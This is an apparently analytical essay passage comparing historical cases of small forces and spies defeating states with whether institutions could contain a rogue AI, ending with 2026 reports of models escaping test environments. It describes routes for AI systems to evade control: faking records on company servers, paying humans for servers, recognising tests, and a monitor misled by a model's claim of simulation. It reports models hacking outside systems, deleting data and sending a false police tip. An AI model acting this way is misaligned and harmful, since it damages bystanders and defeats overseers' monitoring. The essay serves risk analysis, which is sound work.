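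Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes and says the conquistadors had few failed attempts. But Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated in 1520, marched into Florida eight years later with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea. The small forces that conquered whole empires did so where capturing one person could give them control of an army and resentful neighbours could supply another.

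### How often do weaker sides win wars?

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 200 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, and its share of wins rose over time.

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

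The majority in the last period is the smallest possible, 22 wars out of 43. The sides were also less unequal than they sound. Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's total, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and counts a war as unequal if the halved total is still at least five times the weaker side's. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy would therefore count as about ten times as powerful, just enough for the war to qualify as unequal.

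Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to strategy. He opens an article of the same name (2001) with Muhammad Ali's 1974 fight against George Foreman. Ali leaned on the ropes, let Foreman tire himself out with punches, and knocked him out in the eighth round. In war, a direct approach aims to destroy the other side's forces in battle. A guerrilla army takes an indirect approach, avoiding battle and trying to wear down the enemy's will to continue. Arreguín-Toft (2007), in *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys*, explains that guerrillas give up protecting the population in exchange for time. The stronger side should usually win when both sides take the same kind of approach, but the weaker side has the better chance when the approaches are opposite.

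His figures support this, with one qualification. A table from the book, reproduced in a French Ministry of Defence reading note (2013), shows that weaker sides won 14 of 22 wars (63.6%) when the two sides used opposite approaches and 35 of 151 (23.2%) when their approaches matched. The choice of approach made a large difference to the odds, but most of the weaker sides' victories came in wars where the approaches matched, so something else must explain those victories.

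Arreguín-Toft considers and rejects some obvious explanations for why strong countries now lose more often. One is that dictatorships fight better than democracies and there are now fewer of them, but he finds that dictatorships do not win wars more often. Another possibility is that modern rifles, mortars and machine guns spread to poorer countries after the Second World War. His own explanation is meant to hold whatever weapons each side has.

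Results also depend on when the outcome is judged. Arreguín-Toft treats the American campaign in Afghanistan as a victory for the stronger side, won in a few months in 2002. The Taliban had fought directly and lost, but they then switched to an indirect approach, outlasted the Americans and retook Kabul in 2021.

These wars are a poor guide to how often a clever adversary could take control of a state. The weaker side often had the advantage of already being established on the territory where it fought, and it won when the stronger side decided that the war was no longer worth fighting. The Vietnamese communists, for example, never had to threaten Washington. A government fighting for its own survival can't withdraw, and neither can a police force in its own city. The figures do show that a large advantage in resources is unreliable when the adversary can choose a kind of contest in which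 those resources matter less.

### Fuchs, Hall and Philby

Guerrillas have to stay out of the enemy's reach, but a spy inside an organisation can use its resources against it. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, soon after he joined British work on the atomic bomb, and continued after moving to Los Alamos in 1944. Theodore Hall arrived there at 18 as one of the laboratory's youngest physicists. He approached the Soviets on his own initiative later in 1944, while on leave in New York.

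The fences and censors at Los Alamos could do little to stop either physicist, because both needed the secrets to do their jobs. Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core until it explodes, and in 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the bomb. The two physicists helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb sooner. That bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of the American design.

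A German consul told British police in the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but MI5, the domestic security service, discounted the report partly because it came from the Nazi authorities. MI5 investigated Fuchs more than once and cleared him each time. The bomb project needed theoretical physicists, and Fuchs, a quiet and hardworking refugee, did not look like a threat.

Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, soon after he left Cambridge, and in 1940 he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. A senior officer asked Philby's father about his son's communism at university, and accepted the answer that it had been schoolboy nonsense. By the end of 1944, Philby was in charge of the section that worked against Soviet intelligence, so giving it more staff would have put more people under a Soviet agent.

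In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Istanbul, offered to name Soviet agents in Britain, including one in a senior counter-intelligence post. MI6 followed its procedures and passed the offer to Philby in London, who was that agent. He warned Moscow, arranged for MI6 to send him to handle the case, and delayed his journey. Soviet officers removed Volkov before Philby arrived.

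Defenders in Mexico, Peru and London had ample resources, but other people decided how to use them. Cortés recruited the Aztecs' enemies and subjects, Pizarro seized the man the Inca armies obeyed, and Philby became one of the officials who gave the orders. Each defender also misjudged whom it was dealing with. The emperors saw the Spaniards as envoys or raiders they could deal with at leisure, and MI6 saw Philby as a gentleman from a good family. A rule that applied to everyone might have corrected either mistake, but more guards would not have. For instance, MI6 could have required two officers to handle every defector independently, even when it suspected neither officer.

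A Soviet mistake exposed Fuchs and Hall. Soviet agents enciphered their cables with one-time pads, pages of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses the same page twice. During the war, the pads' manufacturers printed some pages twice. American codebreakers had kept copies of the cables, and in a project called Venona they slowly deciphered parts of them. In 1949 they found a wartime cable that drew on a report by Fuchs.

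Neither government wanted to reveal the codebreaking in court, so MI5 needed a confession. It sent William Skardon, a former police detective who could not have followed Fuchs's physics. Over several conversations, Skardon won Fuchs's trust. Fuchs had begun to doubt the Soviet Union and seems to have hoped he could keep his job, and he confessed in January 1950. A court sentenced him to 14 years, and he served nine.

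Hall confessed nothing when FBI agents questioned him in 1951. A cable from 1944 gave his full name, but the FBI had no other evidence it could use at a trial. He moved to England and had a long career as a biophysicist. The public learned of his spying only in the mid-1990s, after the American government released the Venona cables.

Philby came under suspicion in 1951, when two other Soviet agents, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow just before MI5 could question Maclean. Burgess had been living in Philby's house in Washington. MI6 made Philby resign, but many of his colleagues believed he was innocent, and the service later rehired him as an agent in Beirut. In 1962 an old friend, Flora Solomon, told MI5 that he had tried to recruit her before the war. MI6 sent another friend, Nicholas Elliott, to confront him. Philby made a partial confession in January 1963 and escaped to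 Moscow within days.

Philby's Soviet employers also had trouble telling whose side he was on. In 1943 they concluded that he and his Cambridge friends must be working for the British, partly because they could not believe MI6 would hire people with communist pasts.

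## Which of these advantages survive when the adversary is an AI?

A state's advantages over a clever individual rest on ordinary facts about people. They sleep, fear prison, leave traces, need money and shelter, and rely on others who may talk. The Soviet spy Kim Philby, for example, could work in only one place at a time, and an old friend eventually told MI5 about a conversation they'd had before the war. An AI system shares only some of these limits, but it has others that no human has. It stops when its computer stops, and whoever holds it can read it, copy it and restore it to an earlier state.

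The hardest AI adversary to contain would be a rogue AI, a system that acts outside the control of its developers or any authority. Several of the state's advantages hold up well against a rogue AI running on its developer's own computers, but poorly against one that has copied itself to machines nobody is watching.

### Numbers and speed

An AI system can copy itself if it has the hardware, so institutions may not be able to outnumber it the way police outnumber a fugitive. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers and resources even if each was no more capable than a skilled person.

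Karnofsky argued that whoever trains a model has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more computing power than running. He supposed that the first system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer would appear around 2036. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

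In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI made a comparable estimate for hardware that already existed, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. It divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably producing each day by the number needed for one person's daily work. Someone thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily output would match that of about 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a working day, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could do.

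Karnofsky's method also gives a smaller number of copies for a real model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a model needs 300 billion operations per token, which is within the range estimated for GPT-5, that much computing could run about 19 million copies for a year at 240,000 tokens a day each. It could run about 6 million copies at 800,000 tokens a day, or about 600,000 at 8 million. The true numbers would be lower, because chips usually do less useful work per second when running a model than when training one.

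However, Karnofsky was writing about the hardware of 2036, and capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 7 million digital workers would become 32 million after one year and nearly 150 million after two.

The copies could also think faster than people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Compute Forecast*, part of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, a leading company runs a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. At that speed, each copy could do 400 hours of thinking, or ten working weeks, while a guard sleeps for eight hours.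 Amodei adds that the physical world, and the software a model works with, may respond too slowly for it to use all of this speed. A faster model would still have to wait for a bank transfer or a delivery.

All these figures describe hardware that people own, so an AI system's number of copies is granted power rather than inherent power, at least at first. A rogue AI on a rented server has only as many copies as that server can run. Even one that took over every computer OpenAI used would hold a minority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. The defenders could run their own AI systems on the rest.

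Karnofsky anticipates this reply, saying that a balance of power among many AI systems would not help if those systems, including the ones people relied on for help, were willing to coordinate against humans. So the argument from numbers depends heavily on whether the defenders' AIs are loyal. If the defenders can trust the copies they run, both sides have millions of workers, and the side with more chips has more of them. If they can't, every copy they run may end up working for the adversary.

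The largest numbers may not matter much either way. The essay *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, by a self-described non-specialist, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible even with fewer copies. Cortés began his conquest of the Aztec Empire with about 500 men. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the others, much as an attack on a frozen copy of KataGo worked game after game. A conspiracy of a million people would be more varied, but someone would almost certainly inform the police.

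### Legal authority

In Becker's model of crime, a punishment that does not harm the offender (*f* = 0) does not deter him, even if he is certain to be convicted, because the expected utility of the offence remains *U*(*Y*), the full value of the gain. Punishment may not harm an AI system, since such a system has no years of life to spend in prison and, under current law, no property to lose.

Making AI systems legal persons, as companies are, would not fix this by itself. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, gives the example of a self-driving car that injures somebody. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could avoid liability by arguing that the car should pay the damages. If the car owned nothing, this would be "an empty formality" and the victim would get no money.

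*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists several other sanctions. A state could disable or deregister an AI agent, ban it from certain activities, confiscate assets it controls, modify it or destroy it. Kolt sees three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in a sanction that could cost them business. It may be impossible to disable an agent more capable than its overseers. And the threat of sanctions may not deter an agent, because its motives could be quite unlike those of a person or a company.

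Disabling an AI system is still useful when the threat of being disabled doesn't deter it, just as prison protects the public from a man who isn't afraid of prison. It is also legally much easier than imprisoning someone. Police generally need legal grounds to search a suspect's home and a conviction to hold him for years, while a company can inspect its own model or switch it off without asking a judge.

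The law therefore reaches an AI system mainly through the people around it. Chesterman would keep makers responsible for harm and users responsible for misuse. He favours traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and a requirement that companies set aside money for possible damage. Like the banks and phone companies that answer subpoenas, developers and cloud providers have licences, revenue and managers who can go to prison, so a court can order them to shut down a server without the AI system's consent. The law can also reach human accomplices. Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people for jobs in the physical world, and each of those people can be a witness or a defendant.

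Fines and court orders don't always work. A company can't pay more than it owns, so even for a catastrophe, the threat of a fine deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, a court may have no single host to send an order to, and some hosts will be in countries that ignore the order.

Another approach is to build AI systems that obey the law without any threat. Hart thought that a legal system depends on people who take what he called the internal point of view, meaning that they use its rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. Kolt considers whether developers could give AI agents this point of view. Researchers already test whether agents commit insider trading, write deceptive marketing or infringe copyright. In some cases, telling an agent to comply with the law improves its behaviour.

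The same tests may fail with more capable systems. Kolt warns that a superintelligent agent might break rules only in ways that humans can't easily detect. AI agents also often recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Even perfect compliance might protect little. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system the world's financial data, all its laws, and the goal of maximum legal profit. Schneier expects the system to find loopholes, including some that no human would understand or even notice.

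Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would instead give AI agents something to lose. They propose rights to make contracts and own property, which they argue would protect humans by making cooperation worthwhile. In Becker's terms, a court could then set *f* above zero. But an agent with property can also buy computers and hire lawyers. Kolt compares the idea to the legal recognition of corporations, which created powerful bodies able to shape the law for their own purposes.

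### Surveillance

At Farm Hall, the British recorded what ten physicists said aloud and transcribed the parts that seemed important. A developer can record every word that goes into or comes out of its AI system, and every action the system takes on a computer. Many systems also write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. The developer can look at the system's internal activity too, although researchers understand only part of what they find.

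Copying helps even more. A detective can test a suspect's honesty only once or twice before the suspect becomes wary. A developer can put 500 identical copies of a system in the same tempting situation, and none will remember the other trials. If the system steals in 1% of such situations and the trials are independent, the developer has a 99.3% chance of catching it at least once. The same formula explains why repeat offenders end up in prison, but here the offences don't harm the public. This assumes that the copies can't tell a trial from real life, since a system that recognises tests could behave perfectly in all 500.

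METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how extensive this kind of access can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the time, including their unedited chains of thought. It assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to find and stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

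The companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and could remove confidential details from the report. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims, partly to keep good relations with the companies. Investigators working on these terms would miss a good deal, though they would still learn more than they could from outside.

The volume of records is another obstacle. By Epoch AI's figures, it would take about 80 million people, each reading 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, to keep up with what GPT-5 was producing in 2025. So developers have to use software, usually other AI systems, to pick out what a person should see. A complete log may serve mostly to explain a disaster afterwards, as stored DNA did in the case of Joseph DeAngelo.

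A developer can observe a model only on its own hardware. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. If a dangerous model escaped, its developer could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove that none remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

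Nobody needs to steal a model if its developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind. So a developer may have only a few months to watch a new capability closely before models with similar capabilities run in places where nobody keeps a log. The defenders should have better models by then, but how much that protects them depends on whether better models can stop what slightly worse ones can do.

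### Infrastructure

A human fugitive can live in a cabin without electricity, but an AI system needs chips, power, cooling and usually a network connection. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It drew about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, so nobody could build or run such a site in secret.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, using specialised memory and lithography machines from equally few suppliers. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to uranium, whose scarcity let states limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It proposes that governments track where the chips are, stop smuggling and add features that report a chip's location.

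Governments have begun to look at who uses chips as well as who buys them. In a May 2025 policy statement on advanced chips for training AI models, the US Commerce Department warned that suppliers may need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will train models for Chinese customers to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy concerns rivalry between states, and a rogue AI would be unlikely to apply for a licence. But it makes access to chips depend partly on who uses them remotely, and governments could apply the same principle to customers who can't prove who they are.

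Under Barnett's plan for restraining AI, governments would gather all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training above a set amount of computing, and let other states check their compliance. Small customers would rent computing power instead of buying chips, because rented chips stay in large buildings that officials can find.

All this works better against training a model than against running one. A leading model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, Barnett writes, but only a few to run. The number of chips therefore limits the size of a rogue population more than it limits whether one can exist. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers assumed about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 workers per chip. At that rate, ten thousand workers would need about 700 chips and one megawatt of power, a thousandth of what the New Carlisle site uses.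 A million would need about 70,000 chips and 110 megawatts. The estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of ten, but there is clearly some size above which a population is no longer easy to hide.

As algorithms improve, officials could watch every large data centre and still miss the training of a powerful model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years at the slowest rate, or about 28 in two years at the fastest.

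States may also become reluctant to use the chokepoint. Mann observed that democracies are strong against individuals and weak against dominant groups, and Barnett expects something similar with AI. As companies, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI systems, restrictions do more harm, and the companies that sell the systems gain money and influence to resist them. Police can cut off one suspicious customer's server without disrupting much else, but cutting off a model that hospitals and payment systems use would harm many innocent people.

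### Could authorities shut down a rogue population?

To support themselves, any copies that escaped would need to earn money, rent or steal computers, copy themselves to new machines and survive attempts to remove them. In a 2024 analysis, METR found no decisive barrier to agents with these abilities building up a large population. It thought authorities would have trouble shutting down such a population if the agents spread across many hidden groups of computers.

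*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering who has authority. Someone inside a company can order an agent's removal, but no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere on an open network where many organisations' agents interact. Copies that an organisation believes it has retired could keep running unsupervised and taking actions traceable to that organisation. Barnett thinks that even emergency measures such as disrupting the global internet might fail against a dangerous system that had spread.

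Karnofsky describes two ways AI systems might secure a base. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers, so that everything had a lawful human owner. They could also stay on a company's own servers and fake the records, so that managers saw profitable work while the systems did something else. Guzmán's associates and Philby used versions of these methods.

But surviving falls far short of taking control. In the sense used here, a government could contain a rogue population without finding every copy, if it kept the copies from causing serious harm. Barnett accepts that some systems might spread widely and remain far from capable of large-scale harm. The rest of the world would also keep adding computing capacity. Suppose a rogue population held 1% of the world's capacity to run AI agents and could not expand, while the total kept growing 4.6-fold a year.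 Its share would fall to about 0.2% after one year and 0.05% after two.

If the AI population could earn enough to grow faster than everyone else, its share would rise instead. Its growth rate therefore matters more than whether authorities can find every copy. Chip controls directly slow that growth by making it harder to get the new hardware an expanding population needs. They do much less against a population that already has enough computers to carry out a single catastrophic attack.

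### Prior positioning

People start out controlling nearly everything, including the data centres, bank accounts, courts and armies. Developers also have more control over an AI system than the British had at Farm Hall, where they chose only the building. A developer chooses what the system learns from, which instructions it receives, what it can access and whether it keeps memories from one day to the next.

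*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this position without a conflict and without any AI system plotting against them. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike, boycott and complain, and partly because institutions need people. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. An economy that runs on human labour has to keep workers alive and pay them, and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

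For example, governments that rely on taxing their citizens' work have reason to educate them, keep them healthy and give them some say. Rentier states, which live off exports such as oil, have less need to listen to their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing the profits from AI and would need productive citizens less.

Security forces are a more serious case. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, and he can't mistreat the population they come from too badly, because they might overthrow him or stand aside while others did. Any one of them can also refuse an order to shoot. An automated force might never refuse, and it could detect and stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Kulveit and colleagues think governments will automate anyway, because AI officials would be cheaper and faster, would not take bribes if successfully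 controlled, and would help a country keep up with its rivals.

The people who might one day have to switch off an AI system could therefore gradually lose the positions that let them do it. Kolt gives some early examples. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted. Several Claude models helped write the document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. In December 2025, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, said it had written all of his contributions to its own code over the previous thirty days. People asked for this help and could check the results, so none of these examples is a loss of control. But MI6 also chose Philby for his post, and he could do the most damage when he decided how the service would handle a case about himself.

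Norway makes the comparison with oil states less bleak. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast a government's financial need for its citizens' work. Being in place first is therefore an advantage, and a country could protect it by law, for instance by requiring human commanders for armed units. But Norway's soldiers and judges are still human, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government relies on its citizens for neither revenue nor staff. Kulveit and colleagues would add that countries with such rules may fall behind rivals without them. The strength of the pressure to drop these rules probably depends on whether the major powers can agree on limits, since few governments will accept being much weaker than their neighbours.

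The answer for most of the five advantages depends on where the AI runs and who staffs the institutions around it.

| Advantage | Verdict against AI | Assumption behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance on the developer's own computers | Stronger | Someone trustworthy checks the records in time, and the system can't reliably tell tests from real use |
| Infrastructure, against training and large populations | Stronger | Chips stay concentrated, and better algorithms don't shrink the hardware needed too far |
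| Prior positioning, while people run the main institutions | Stronger | People still decide what the system can reach and can afford to withdraw it |
| Legal authority | Weaker | The system has little to lose, but its developers, hosts and helpers obey courts |
| Surveillance after the weights have spread | Weaker | Copies run on hardware whose owners keep no useful records |
| Infrastructure, against small populations | Weaker | A few hundred chips are enough to do serious harm |
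| Numbers | Reversed | Copies obtain hardware and work together, and defenders lack enough AI systems they can trust |
| Prior positioning, after AI replaces officials, police and soldiers | Reversed | The systems in those posts don't reliably act in people's interests |

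## How have institutions coped with misbehaving AI agents so far?

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form they should not have sent, reached data that its owners had put behind a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on the tool they used to read web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

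Anthropic found these cases in its own tests and internal use. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This was a simple form of prior positioning, because Anthropic owned the connection and could close it without working out why the models had misbehaved or what they might try next. But Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to observe how a model behaves on the live web, where the misbehavior occurred.

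### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings. The model submitted the site's form to the police, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

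Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of any detective's time. Police also get false tips from people, and their usual sorting process handled this one before anyone knew an AI system had sent it. That process might fail if thousands of copies of the system each sent a different, plausible tip.

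The police had no practical way to trace the tip to Anthropic. Anthropic had the records it needed from the first day, but for weeks nobody there looked at the right one.

### Agents that left their test environments

The more serious incidents became public that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, this was the first documented case of an AI agent breaking out of a test on its own and attacking another company's live systems.

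In response, Anthropic reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents, the earliest from April, according to PBS. In August it found a fourth, from January, while gathering files for the evaluator METR. It described all four in September.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | When it happened | When Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | January 2026 | 9 September |
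| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | April 2026 or later | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | April 2026 or later | 30 July |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped | April 2026 or later | 30 July |

All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

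These four incidents are poor evidence that AI systems can outwit the people guarding them, because those people hadn't properly secured the systems. The OpenAI incident is better evidence, since its agent broke out of the environment meant to contain it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

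Anthropic also paused some of its training and moved staff to security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Why did detection take so long?

The records of these incidents were good enough to reconstruct runs of 10 to 34 hours, but nobody read them in time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in its own files, and it began looking only after a competitor's disclosure.

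Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a whole set of runs that also had internet access. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of the search. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The people who designed this search also already knew what the four incidents looked like.

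Anthropic has also tried to shorten the delay. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much more useful than a better archive because it can act during the hours that an attack takes. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the past incidents, they caught the behaviour reliably.

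A different set of monitors did worse. They check a model's written chain of thought after the event for sabotage or extreme recklessness, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the harm wasn't real. An auditor with complete records has the same problem if she accepts the suspect's account of what he was doing.

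Another question is how soon victims should be told. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, lists disclosure standards and monitoring among the questions that the summer's incidents left open. In Philadelphia, the police had to wait for Anthropic to find the tip and decide to tell them.

### What did regulators do?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, acted first. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that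 month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC used an old power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices. It did not have to understand the models, because the law applies to the companies first. But consumer law fits these incidents awkwardly, because the FTC usually deals with how a company treats its customers, and the owners of the hacked systems were mostly bystanders.

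The European Union had a law written specifically for AI, the AI Act. By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the act against developers of the most advanced models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people.

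The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

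Both companies replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Whether the AI Act covers the incidents is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be closed. A company could argue that the exemption holds because it intended an internal test, and the Commission could answer that the model acted on real systems, which makes it a real-world test regardless of intent. People familiar with the Commission's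 plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks that the rules address. An unreleased model running without its safeguards is an obvious place for that risk to appear, but the company's reading of the exemption would remove the law's protection there. If the courts accept that reading, legislators will have to change the text.

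Officials' authority over the companies has worked only to the extent that they asked for documents and got answers. As of 6 December, about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. That pace is tolerable for changing how a company runs its tests, but far too slow to stop an agent that finishes its work in a day and a half.

### Did any of the models try to take control?

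Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned exercises. The models did not hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and each run involved a single copy. The incidents therefore do not show what happens when many AI agents work together against an institution.

Anthropic found these incidents by reading transcripts, a method less likely to catch a model that disguised its actions well. The lack of concealment in the known cases is therefore less reassuring about models in general than about those cases.

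Anthropic blames the incidents on what it calls recklessness, a readiness to cause harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote.

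Researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence about whether their targets were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped in the original run once it identified its targets as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

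Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often, though punishment played no part. It seems to have had something like Hart's internal point of view towards the rules, much more so than Mythos 5.

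In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time that was true, so it is hard to tell how they would act on the real internet.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

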